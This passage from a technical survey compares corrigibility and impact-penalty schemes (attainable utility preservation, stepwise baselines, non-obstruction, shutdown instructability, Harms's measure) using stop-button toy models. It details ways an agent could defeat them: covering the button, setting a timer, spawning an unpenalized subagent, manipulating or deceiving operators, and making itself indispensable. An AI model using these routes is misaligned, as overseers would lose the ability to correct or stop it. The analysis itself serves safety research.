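| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
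| AUP, stepwise, no rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, idle from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, idle from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

AUP agents that used the starting state as their baseline, or that had no rollouts, left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1. AUP is useless in these gridworlds at that weight because the agent never reaches the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all attainable utility, so it is worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

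Krakovna and colleagues got a different result with the starting state as the reference. In their tests of the same gridworld, every penalty using it left the switch on. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. They could not run their own version of the stepwise reference there, so the only evidence that it passes comes from Turner and colleagues.

Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to produce conservative behaviour. This supports the idea that being able to achieve one goal correlates with being able to achieve others, at least in a very small world.

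As with the idle world, the off-switch result is less reassuring when people press the button in response to what the agent does. In the stop-button example, suppose a press also turns the agent off, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. The agent is certain to stay on if it does nothing or covers the button, but has only a 1/2 chance of staying on if it works openly. With rollouts, AUP therefore penalizes the agent for working openly but not for covering the button. A larger set of goals might reverse this, depending on how many of them require a usable button.

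### Why the agent leaves the door open

Rollouts penalize an action for its delayed effects but give the agent no reason to prevent those effects afterwards. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

In the rollout that follows opening the door, the agent does nothing more, so the door stays open and the vase breaks. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is part of the reference world. Closing the door does not remove the earlier penalty. Under AUP, it would even add a second one, because saving the vase is also a change from what would happen by default.

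An idle world that branches off at the start gives the right incentive here. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the same reference makes the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise reference removes the incentive for all offsetting, including offsetting that people want, such as closing the door.

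In Krakovna's other example, an agent must drive along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default. Further on there is a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road. The rollout after accelerating includes the collision, so the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it ever happens. When the car reaches the light, doing nothing would hit the pedestrian, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on and would probably be penalized for stopping.

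Krakovna would keep the idle world as the reference and prevent unwanted offsetting by rewarding the agent for every step in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harmful consequences of a finished task. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid shutdown, which is a serious drawback in a scheme meant to support corrigibility.

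Krakovna also suggests restarting the idle world whenever the agent receives a reward, if rewards are rare and mark completed work. If the agent was rewarded for saving a vase, the vase would then be safe in the idle world too, while an open door would still count against the agent until it reached the shop. A cover on the stop button would also count against the agent until it was rewarded for the job, after which the cover would be part of the idle world.

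### The stop button, one step at a time

To apply the stepwise reference to the stop-button example, we can split the job into two steps. In the first, the agent starts work and any fault becomes visible. The operator then presses the button or leaves it alone. In the second, the agent finishes the job unless the operator has stopped it. The features that count are whether the button is usable, whether the job is finished, and whether the operator has pressed the button.

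Without rollouts, the agent is never penalized for a press, because the press has already happened in both worlds by the time the agent compares its second step with doing nothing. If the operator also calls a mechanic, the call adds no penalty for the same reason. The agent is penalized λ for finishing the job and λ for covering the button, so working openly is worth 5 − λ/2 and covering the button is worth 9 − 2λ. It works openly when λ is between 8/3 and 10. With the idle world and the same three features, the range was only 4 to 5.

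Suppose the agent can also set a timer that covers the button just before the operator can reach it. Like the ordinary cover, this reduces the reward by 1. When the agent sets the timer, the button is still usable. At the next step, the button is covered whether the agent acts or does nothing. The agent is therefore penalized only for finishing the job, so the timer is worth 9 − λ, which is worth more than working openly whenever λ is below 8.

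Rollouts close this gap. The rollout after setting the timer includes a covered button, so the agent is penalized immediately. But the rollout after starting work openly includes a button press in half of all cases, because the operator will respond to a fault even if the agent does nothing more. This reduces the value of working openly by another λ/2.

| Reference | Work openly | Cover the button, then work | Set a timer, then work | λ for which the agent works openly |
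|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle from the start | 5 − λ | 9 − 2λ | 9 − 2λ | 4 to 5 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 5 − λ/2 | 9 − 2λ | 9 − λ | 8 to 10 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 5 − λ | 9 − 2λ | 9 − 2λ | 4 to 5 |

With rollouts, the stepwise reference gives the same values as the idle world. If the operator's call to a mechanic counts too, again no λ makes the agent work openly. The designers could leave out the rollouts and count the timer as a fourth feature, but they would have to think of every such device in advance.

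The choice of reference still affects what the agent does after a press. Under the idle reference, the agent would gain by undoing the consequences of the press, for example by cancelling the call to the mechanic. The call is already part of both worlds under the stepwise reference, so cancelling it would be a new impact.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise reference is a particular problem when doing nothing would crash a moving car, because it switches to inaction at every moment of the drive. If the reference is instead inaction from the start, the car may never have left the garage. However, Lindner and colleagues point out that this reference is also unsafe if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

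A dangerous null action distorts the penalty in two ways. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash. The agent is not penalized for effects that the crash would have had anyway, such as spilling coffee in the car. But it is penalized each time it turns the wheel to stay on the road, because the turn prevents the crash that happens in the rollout. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better reference policy, such as following the road, but note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task.

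Even a harmless null action causes problems as a baseline if small disturbances grow. For example, moving around a room might eventually change the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such an environment almost anything the agent does will look very different from doing nothing. If λ is high, the agent does nothing, but if λ is low enough for the agent to work, the penalty may not deter real harm, because it applies to harmful effects and to chaotic but unimportant ones alike. The penalty interferes less with normal work if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have these effects than if ordinary actions such as moving do.

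The problem is worse for more capable agents. An agent with an excellent physics model can foresee many more consequences of a small movement, and limiting its foresight would also limit its ability to avoid side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend having the agent ignore fine detail. Lindner and colleagues reply that some chaotic effects, such as the weather, also appear in coarse descriptions, and that an advanced agent may change how it represents the world.

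### Escaping the penalty with a subagent

The timer is a crude example of a more general way around the stepwise reference. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an agent that builds a subagent with the same goal and no impact penalty, then does nothing forever. Because the original agent is already doing nothing, the actual and reference worlds are identical in a deterministic environment, and the penalty is zero. The subagent can pursue the goal without restriction, as long as the original agent remains able to do nothing.

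This works however the designers measure distance. Even Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of unrelated variables gives no protection, because whatever the subagent does to them happens in both worlds. If the idle world branched off at the start instead, the same list would detect the subagent's effects, since it measures changes regardless of who caused them.

Krakovna replied that the argument concerns delayed effects, which a stepwise reference without rollouts misses even when there is no subagent. With rollouts, the agent compares a future that contains the subagent with one that doesn't. If the designers choose auxiliary goals that the subagent will achieve and an idle agent won't, the agent is penalized for building the subagent. Krakovna suggested a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed, so that the designers wouldn't need to define what a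 subagent is.

Armstrong gave two answers. The first is that AUP is meant to limit what the agent could do, but in a rollout the agent does nothing while the subagent acts, so the comparison limits only what the subagent actually does. In Armstrong's example, an auxiliary goal rewards pressing a red button. An ordinary AUP agent would avoid learning to teleport, since this would make the button easier to reach. The subagent may learn to teleport as long as it does not press the button.

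Armstrong's other answer is that the penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job in an acceptable way. The agent incurs the subagent penalty only once, but it may incur a penalty for ordinary work at every step. If the subagent penalty is 20 and the penalty for each step of ordinary work is 1, building the subagent gives a smaller total penalty for any job longer than 20 steps. Krakovna agreed that the winding road adds to the incentive to build a subagent, because an agent that lets a subagent drive no longer incurs a penalty for each turn.

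The penalty for building the subagent may be small. According to Armstrong's *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful, a powerful subagent has many ways to fix the original agent's expected auxiliary rewards and so keep the penalty very low. The same approach would work if the penalty were measured against the idle world, although a changing environment could make it easier or harder.

In Armstrong's results, whether a subagent undermines the penalty depends on what the penalty requires. The agent can use a subagent to get around a requirement never to gain an ability, but not a requirement to keep one. If the agent has to keep an ability constant, a subagent lets it increase that ability but not reduce it. The penalty is weakest at stopping the agent from gaining power, which is the difficult case for corrigibility.

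### What people expected the agent to do

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested explaining what people mean by impact with a different reference, namely what the human expected the agent to do. In Shah's traffic example, under the stepwise reference, every other driver has an enormous impact on you by staying awake, because if they all did nothing there would be accidents and a huge traffic jam. But people expect normal driving, so they see almost no impact in it, whereas they do see an impact when a driver falls asleep and causes an accident.

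Krakovna replied that doing nothing could also mean the other drivers never left their garages. Shah objected that the roads would then always be empty in the reference world, so you would constantly feel affected by being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour. A human life also has no equivalent of the start of an episode, so it is unclear when a person's inaction should begin.

Krakovna's main answer was that the human's expectation is a counterfactual too, because someone has to model what would have happened if the agent had behaved as expected. Working out that expectation also requires a lot of subjective information, and there may be no single expectation. People can be surprised by someone's behaviour and still think that they should have expected it. Shah accepted this. Shah had offered the idea as an account of what people would call impactful, and had not claimed that it was the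 best way to prevent a catastrophe.

The stop-button example shows how such a reference could help. Suppose the operator expects the agent to work openly, any fault is the same in both worlds, and the same three features count. Working openly matches the reference and is worth 5. Covering the button creates one difference in a sound job and three in a faulty one, where the agent also finishes the job and avoids a press. Covering is therefore worth 9 − 2λ. Doing nothing is worth −λ because it creates one difference in either case: a sound job goes unfinished, or a faulty one doesn't lead to a press. The agent works openly for any λ above 2, and a very large λ no longer makes it idle.

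The result depends on the operator having the right expectation. If the operator has learned from experience to expect a covered button, covering it is worth 9 and working openly is worth 5 − 2λ, so the penalty discourages working openly instead of covering the button.

### Nayebi's ordering of values

In the schemes above, one penalty has to keep the agent both harmless and correctable. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, separates these aims. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in descending order of weight:

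1. Deference: 1 for waiting for a human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty based on AUP.
5. Task reward.

The low-impact penalty allows for an agent that isn't sure what state the world is in. Let b′ be its beliefs about the next state after its move and the human's reply, and b<sub>∅</sub> its beliefs if it does nothing. For k auxiliary functions u<sub>i</sub>, each of which gives a state a score between 0 and 1, the penalty is

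(1/k) · Σ<sub>i</sub> |E<sub>b∅</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>] − E<sub>b′</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>]|

In the 2025 version, the null action leaves the world as it is, so b<sub>∅</sub> is the agent's current belief. The agent would then be penalized for changes that would happen without it. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi instead uses stepwise inaction, in which the environment and the people in it carry on for one step while the agent does nothing.

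The proof that the agent defers to the human relies on giving deference enough weight to outweigh the other terms, and does not depend on either definition. In the stop-button example, working openly corresponds to waiting for approval, and covering the button corresponds to acting without it. If deference has weight α<sub>1</sub>, the task has weight 1 and the other terms are left out, working openly is worth 5 + α<sub>1</sub> and covering the button is worth 9 − α<sub>1</sub>, so the agent prefers to work openly whenever α<sub>1</sub> is above 2. The designers avoid searching for a workable λ only because they directly reward the behaviour they want, in a game where the agent has just three possible moves.

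Outside that game, an agent could wait for approval of a plan that includes a timer. The switch-access penalty is computed only one step ahead, so it would miss a timer that covers the button several steps later, just as the stepwise reference without rollouts does. The human would have to notice the timer and reject the plan.

The null action still determines which approved jobs count as harmless. Nayebi's weights make the smallest possible impact penalty outweigh any possible gain in task reward. If finishing a job changes an auxiliary score and a refusal changes none, the agent would prefer a refusal and could choose truthful messages that make one more likely. Nayebi's proof avoids this case by assuming that some truthful message brings the impact to zero.

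For longer tasks, Nayebi adds a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. A corrigible agent may not make a move expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. The proof assumes that doing nothing has no effect on control, which is doubtful for an agent driving a car. Since no move short of shutdown lowers the meter's expected level, an allowed move must normally leave that expected level unchanged. The guarantee is weak over long periods. Over T rounds, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level x is at most exp(−x²/2T), and for 100 rounds this bound is above 0.99 for every level.

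Nayebi defines the action that creates a subagent so that it also copies the five utilities into the new agent. The impact penalty then doesn't have to detect subagents, but a device built through ordinary actions, such as the timer, would not inherit the utilities. The designers also need a model of what the world does while the agent is idle. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate this, so that the agent's own policy would not affect the reference.

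## Requiring the agent to do no worse than its absence

An agent with an impact penalty will depart from the reference world whenever the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A minimum standard instead requires that people be able to do at least as well with the agent as they could without it, so a policy that leaves them worse off fails however much reward it earns. Leaving people better off doesn't count against the agent, so the designers don't need a weight λ to balance useful work against impact.

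The standard also differs from attainable utility preservation (AUP) because it measures how well people could pursue their goals, while AUP tracks how well the agent could pursue various goals.

### Turner's non-obstruction

Alexander Turner, one of the creators of AUP, proposed a standard of this kind, called non-obstruction, to explain why people want corrigible agents. Let S be a set of goals that a human might have. Each goal P assigns a payoff to every way things could turn out, and a human policy function pol(P) returns the plan the human would follow to achieve P. An AI with policy π<sub>AI</sub> is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every P in S,

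V<sub>P</sub>(on; pol(P), π<sub>AI</sub>) ≥ V<sub>P</sub>(off; pol(P), π<sub>AI</sub>)

V<sub>P</sub> is the human's attainable utility for P, the payoff the human can expect from following pol(P). Turner would measure it over a limited period, such as a year, and tolerate a tiny loss. The set of goals also has to exclude those that every AI obstructs, such as "nobody ever switches on an AI".

The AI's single policy must satisfy the inequality for many goals at once. In Turner's illustration, people who leave the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses for them, and pancakes become possible too. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs everyone who would rather have donuts or dogs, and always picking donuts or always picking dogs obstructs someone as well. But people's plans depend on their goals, so an AI can avoid obstructing them by letting them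 choose. Letting them correct it is one way to do this. Manipulation usually fails the standard. An AI shopping assistant that gets every customer to buy blue shoes, whatever colour they wanted, obstructs most of them.

An AI can still be corrigible without being non-obstructive, or the reverse. It might accept every correction but act so fast that the corrections come too late. Another AI might hide, pay for the little electricity it uses and eventually destroy itself, which would obstruct almost nobody even though nobody could correct it.

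The result also depends on how capable the human is. A superintelligent human might lose little when someone switches on an AI that maximises paperclips, whereas ordinary people would lose almost everything. Turner doesn't expect anyone to compute the human policy function, and offers non-obstruction as a conceptual frame for analysing an AI, not as a training objective. Some of the objections below matter much more if an agent has to apply the inequality itself.

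### The stop button with two human goals

In the stop-button example, suppose the operator either wants the job done or, perhaps because of a fault, wants it not done. Getting the result they want is worth 10 to the operator, who can't do the job by hand. If the agent works openly, the operator can leave the button alone if they want the job done and press it if they don't.

| Situation | Operator wants the job done | Operator wants it not done |
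|---|---|---|
| Agent off | 0 | 10 |
| Agent works openly | 10 | 10 |
| Agent covers the button, then works | 10 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing | 0 | 10 |

Covering the button fails the standard, because an operator who doesn't want the job done would be better off without the agent. Working openly and doing nothing both pass. If the agent maximises its own reward among the policies that pass, it works openly for an expected reward of 5, since covering the button for a reward of 9 is ruled out.

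The comparison has to apply to each goal separately. If the two goals are equally likely, the operator can expect 5 whether the agent is off or the button is covered, so a standard based on the average would allow the cover.

Now suppose there is a second machine with no working button. If the agent were off, the operator would start this machine before finding out whether the job should be done. The agent's absence is then worth 10 for the first goal and 0 for the second, the same as covering the button. Covering the button now meets the standard, and the agent covers it because that earns the most. If the operator would wait while the agent was on but idle, instead of starting the second machine, then doing nothing fails the standard, because an operator who wants the job done gets 0 instead of 10.

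### Shutdown as a causal graph

Carey and Everitt gave non-obstruction a formal version for a single shutdown request. They represent the shutdown problem as a causal graph, in which each arrow leads from a cause to an effect, possibly through other variables:

D<sub>1</sub> → H → D<sub>2</sub> → S → U

D<sub>1</sub> is the agent's first decision and H is the human's request, with H = 0 for a request to shut down. D<sub>2</sub> is the agent's response. S records whether the agent and any subagents have shut down, with S = 0 if they have, and U is the human's utility. The graph separates the response D<sub>2</sub> from the shutdown S because an agent might try to obey but have subagents that keep running, or a human might shut the agent down whatever it decides.

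The basic comparison is between E[U], the human's expected utility under the agent's policy, and E[U<sub>S=0</sub>], their expected utility if something forces the agent to shut down after its first decision. The reference policy is therefore to make the same first decision and then shut down. It diverges from the agent's policy later than Turner's reference does, in which nobody switches the agent on.

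Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that someone sets the request by intervention, so the agent must be certain to shut down even where the human would not actually have asked.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever E[U | information] < E[U<sub>S=0</sub> | information], where the information is what the human knows at the time. A vigilant human may also request unnecessary shutdowns.
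- Caution: E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, cautious and certain to leave the human vigilant. Vigilance depends on both the human and the agent, because the agent can deceive the human or withhold information they need. All three conditions concern behaviour, so testing them doesn't require access to the agent's intentions.

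Caution is necessary because the two worlds branch late. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's power supply, so that shutting it down would cut the power. A vigilant human would not ask for a shutdown, and the agent would do better than E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] just by keeping the power on. The comparison misses the problem because the agent has already made itself indispensable in both worlds, much as the stepwise reference misses a cover already on the button.

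If all three conditions hold, E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. The designers can choose the zero point of U. If they set it at what the human could have had without the agent, the human can expect to do at least that well.

### Obedience, vigilance and non-obstruction

Checking outcomes against the human's present values is not enough to test whether the human is in control. In Carey and Everitt's example, a user is equally likely to like or dislike talking to a chatbot. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0. The chatbot can also manipulate users so that they ask for the opposite of what they want. If it obeys users without manipulating them, the expected value to them is 1/2. The expected value is also 1/2 if it manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask, because the two reversals cancel out.

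The difference appears when the human's values change. If the user only wants the chatbot to do what it is told, the manipulative chatbot gives the user a utility of −1, while shutting it down would give 0. Carey and Everitt therefore define a policy as non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] still holds under every change in a given set of changes to the human's values and behaviour.

Their theorem concerns changes that preserve vigilance, meaning the human remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all such changes.

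Obedience and vigilance are sufficient because both still hold after any change of this kind. The change preserves the human's vigilance, and the agent stays obedient because obedience concerns what happens when someone forces a request, whatever the human's reasons for making one. If the human's information implies that continuing is worse than shutting down, the human asks for a shutdown and the agent shuts down, so the result is the same as in the reference world. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The average over all cases therefore can't be below E[U<sub>S=0</sub>].

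For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in some situation. Imagine a human who asks for a shutdown in that situation and loses an amount α if the agent carries on. If α is large enough, this human would be better off with a shutdown, so the policy is obstructive. If the agent sometimes fails to ensure vigilance, a similar argument works with a human who loses α when the agent continues after it should have stopped.

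The proof allows α to be as large as necessary, so an agent can fail even if it rarely disobeys. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 and an agent is worth 10 to the human except in the one case in a million when it disobeys. The agent is obstructive for anyone who would lose more than about 10 million from that disobedience. Caution is not among the theorem's conditions, so an agent can meet them and still make itself indispensable.

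Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human wouldn't stop it, because the benefit outweighs the harm.

### What the conditions require of designers

Carey and Everitt use these conditions to analyse causal indifference, a scheme Jessica Taylor described in 2016. The agent considers two reference worlds, one where something forces a shutdown request and one where something prevents it. It maximises the sum of its shutdown reward in the first and its normal reward in the second.

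In the stop-button example, let the shutdown reward be −k if the agent keeps working after a request and 0 if it stops. Working with the button uncovered is worth 10, and covering it is worth 9 − k because the request can't get through. Even if covering the button took away no reward and added 0.5 by keeping off the rain, it would be worth only 10.5 − k, so the agent would leave the button uncovered for any k above 0.5. Utility indifference lacks this safeguard because it leaves out the world in which the request arrives.

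However, the agent's objective doesn't depend on whether the operator would actually make the request. If distracting the operator added 0.5 to the value of the job, the agent would do it, because it would still stop in the world where something forces the request, and the operator would then not be vigilant. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which agents with either kind of indifference manipulate a human, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they want.

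Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any chosen reward, but only among policies that meet all three conditions. This guarantees shutdown instructability if such a policy exists. But the definitions of vigilance and caution include the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. For caution, designers could use AUP or the future-task reward, although both have their own reference policies.

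Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though not knowledge of human values. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had already handed its work to other agents. Ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and return control to people responsibly.

### Restarts and other AIs in the reference world

Turner's proposal met with several objections. The first came from a commenter who said that people would probably just try again if the AI were off, a difficulty Armstrong and Levinstein had acknowledged in their own scheme. The commenter imagined this happening after each of hundreds of failures. The reference world would then be almost the same as the actual one, except for people who eventually gave up.

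The same problem arises in the stop-button example if the operator would restart the agent whenever it failed to start. An agent that covers the button would then compare itself with a restarted agent that also covers the button. The values would be 10 and 0 in both worlds, so covering the button would meet the requirement.

Turner replied that, reasonably interpreted, the comparison is with what people could achieve through their own efforts over, say, a month, without restarting the AI or switching on another like it. This restores the values of 0 and 10 for the agent's absence, so the cover fails again. But the designers then have to decide which of people's likely reactions to leave out of the reference world.

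Other AIs create a similar problem. If a hostile AI would soon destroy everyone anyway, an AI that destroys everyone first is non-obstructive. Less extreme cases can build up gradually. Turner imagines people switching on a series of AIs that each maximise clicks on advertisements, so that everyone becomes slightly less able to pursue other goals. An AI that people switch on at the end of the series easily counts as non-obstructive, even if it barely helps, because people would already be so badly off without it.

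Turner suggests comparing with an earlier time instead, such as the early 21st century. This would show the total loss, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the latest AI. A harmless AI at the end of the series could fail the comparison because of damage the others did.

A critic of non-obstruction considered another reference, a world in which no powerful optimiser for any of the relevant goals ever exists, but found it hard to define because people with enhanced brains might count as powerful optimisers. The timing of the comparison also matters. Suppose one AI is non-obstructive and someone builds a second that permanently secures a narrow goal. Switching off the first AI at that point would leave the narrow goal secure. If the first AI must satisfy non-obstruction again from then on, it has to protect that goal or shut down, even if it could undo the damage. Measuring from before the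 second AI existed would avoid this, but Turner wants non-obstruction to hold at every stage after people switch an AI on.

### When people plan badly

The critic's main concern was that people might make a serious mistake without the AI. In the critic's example, they accidentally release an optimiser that creates a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. This reference world is extremely good by the standard of the hairstyle goal and bad by the standard of most others. A non-obstructive AI has to do at least as well for the hairstyle goal, so it can't encourage people to stop and think if the delay would make that utopia any worse. It might even take irreversible steps to secure the utopia before people realise they don't want it.

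Turner thought this unlikely, because people can generally find reasonable ways to pursue whatever goal they have. Another participant suggested that people might make similar mistakes for every goal, so no goal would do much better than the rest. The critic saw no reason to expect the mistakes to be so similar across goals.

Assuming that people plan well is also dangerous. If the human policy function describes perfect planners, non-obstruction allows an AI to adopt a policy that gives excellent results to people who never make a mistake and terrible ones to everyone else.

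One repair would be to compare the agent with people who don't have it but know everything it knows. The agent would then have less reason to hide information from real people. The critic later doubted that this would work, since real people don't have that knowledge. Suppose the cover on the stop button has a combination lock and only the agent knows the code. An operator with all the agent's knowledge could open it and press the button. If the agent also assumes such an operator when it predicts the cover's effect, it concludes that the cover doesn't stop the operator from pressing the button, even though the real operator can't reach it. Assuming the extra knowledge only in the reference world closes this loophole but may set a standard too high for a useful agent to meet.

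Turner replied that non-obstruction is meant to explain the benefits of corrigibility in the real world, where people pursue their goals reasonably well. This is a fair defence of non-obstruction as a conceptual frame, but an agent that applied the inequality would still need a model of how people plan, and errors in that model could lead it to accept harmful policies.

### When no goal may lose anything

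Even with an accurate model, the standard can forbid help that people would want. The critic's example is a policy that would reduce the payoff for one goal by 1 and increase it by 10 for every other goal. A non-obstructive AI would have to reject this policy in favour of one that adds 1 for a single goal and nothing for the rest.

This requirement can prevent the AI from sharing useful information. Suppose people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and their present plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. If it tells people about this plan, they will probably adopt it. The payoff for Q would then fall slightly, so the AI has to keep quiet.

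Turner argued that an AI can sometimes help people pursue either of two opposite goals, for example by giving them a lot of money and then shutting down. The critic replied that this works only if people use the money competently. If a hidden error in their software turned an attempt to minimise something into an attempt to maximise it, the extra money would make the result worse.

Turner and the critic agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to provide at least 98% of what people could attain without it. The AI could then tell people about the better plan, because 99% is above the minimum. It could also let people spend a few thousand years considering what they want, if the delay lost them less than 2% of the value they could eventually attain. The critic had no general method for choosing the margin.

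A margin also weakens the protection for the stop button. If the agent covers the button at random in 2% of jobs, an operator who doesn't want the job done can expect a value of 9.8, exactly 98% of the value without the agent. The agent's own expected reward rises from 5 to 5.08, so it would use the whole margin. This agent would fail Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, which allows no exceptions.

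Another idea was to maximise the average over all goals, so that large gains for some could make up for small losses for others. The critic first proposed this but later decided it looked nothing like corrigibility. If nine operators in ten want the job done, a covered button gives an average of 9 across all ten, compared with 1 if the agent is off. An average standard would therefore allow the agent to override the operator who wants it to stop.

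### Measuring how far people can change the agent

Turner has also proposed a measure of corrigibility that doesn't compare the AI with its absence. Instead, it varies what the human does while the AI is running. Let π<sub>t</sub><sup>H</sup> be the human's policy now and π<sub>n</sub><sup>AI</sup> the AI's policy at a later time n. The AI's policy-modification corrigibility is

max<sub>p</sub> I(π<sub>t</sub><sup>H</sup>; π<sub>n</sub><sup>AI</sup>)

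given the current state and the AI's current policy. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much the AI's later policy reveals about the human's earlier one. The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the policies that the human could think of and follow.

Suppose the operator can press the stop button or leave it alone, and pressing it switches the agent to a policy of staying off. If the button works, the agent's later policy shows exactly what the operator did, so the measure is 1 bit. The measure falls to about 0.32 bits if the button works half the time, and to 0 if it is covered. The second machine doesn't change these values, because the measure doesn't depend on what would happen if the agent were off.

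Designers still have to decide which human policies to include and how far ahead to look. If the set includes removing the cover with a crowbar, and the operator could do so in time, the covered button also scores 1 bit. Turner uses the range of available human policies to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. In an example about choosing the colour of a wall, persuasion doesn't reduce the AI's corrigibility, because the human has policies that ignore the persuasion. Corrigibility falls if manipulation sometimes works whatever the human does, and it falls to the minimum if the AI forces a colour on the human.

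A high score doesn't mean that the AI does what people ask. If a faulty connection made the agent stop when the operator left the button alone and continue when the operator pressed it, the agent would still score 1 bit. Trivial changes also count, so an agent with a covered button that lets the operator choose among eight languages for its messages scores 3 bits, more than an agent with a working button and no other settings. The measure also doesn't account for what people lose in making a correction. Turner notes that an AI could score highly even if it killed the human just before adopting the policy they had requested, and warns that having a capable AI maximise the measure would be unsafe.

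## Using inaction or randomness to define uninfluenced human values

An agent can obey every correction and still do what it would have done anyway if it controls which corrections people give, either by deciding what they know or by changing what they care about. The policy counterfactual avoids this by relying on what people would have said under a default policy, but then their actual instructions have no effect. A scheme that lets those instructions control the agent needs another way to recognise improper influence. Several proposals compare people's values with the values they would have had if the agent had done nothing or acted at random.

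In the discussion under Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Paul Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined a useful concept of corrigibility. Even ensuring that an AI's answers are informative or accurate was an unsolved part of the problem.

### A warning and a false reassurance

Suppose the job in the stop-button example has a fault that only the agent has noticed. The operator wants to stop faulty jobs but doesn't know whether this job is faulty, and without advice presses the button with probability 1/2. A truthful warning from the agent raises this probability to 1, and a false reassurance lowers it to 0. Talking takes no effort, and the agent always obeys the button. As before, the agent gets 10 for a finished job and 0 for a stopped one.

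A plain maximiser gives the false reassurance. To discourage this, the designers could subtract λ times the change in the probability of a press relative to a reference policy of saying nothing. But the warning and the reassurance both change the probability by 1/2, so the penalty is λ/2 for each. The table also shows what happens if the reference policy is to give a truthful warning.

| What the agent says | Chance of a press | No penalty | Reference: say nothing | Reference: truthful warning |
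|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 − λ/2 |
| Truthful warning | 1 | 0 | −λ/2 | 0 |
| False reassurance | 0 | 10 | 10 − λ/2 | 10 − λ |

With silence as the reference, the agent lies if λ is below 10 and says nothing if λ is above 10. No value of λ makes it warn the operator. With the truthful warning as the reference, it gives the warning whenever λ is above 10. But designers who can write that reference policy have already decided what counts as informing someone, which is what they wanted to learn from the comparison. That decision is easy in this example but much harder when the agent chooses which of many true things to mention.

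### Harms's measure of corrigibility

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal, and suggested a formula for it. The principal is the person the agent serves, V stands for the principal's values, and π<sub>0</sub> is the null policy, under which the agent always takes the null action. An agent with policy π scores

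corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π<sub>0</sub>))

The first factor depends on Harms's definition of power. People have power over some part of the world if their values affect it through their actions. To measure this, Harms draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution Q that favours simple values. Each set of values gives a score to every outcome d. Power is then

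E[v(d) | the person acts on v] − E[v(d) | the person acts on v′]

In both terms, the rest of the world responds as though the person's true values were v′, so an agent gets no credit for reading people's values and ignoring their actions.

Harms's example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring the right dish 70% of the time, and each wrong dish 15% of the time, she can expect a meal worth 44.5. If random values had determined her order, each dish would have been equally likely, and her meal would have been worth 13.3 on average. Her power, given these values, is the difference, about 31. Servants who never make a mistake raise it to about 57. But if they read her body language and always bring her favourite dish, her power is 0, because her orders don't affect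 what she gets.

Averaging over all the values in Q gives the person's power in general. Q must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the agent could raise its score by changing which values people are likely to have, for instance by making those values more random.

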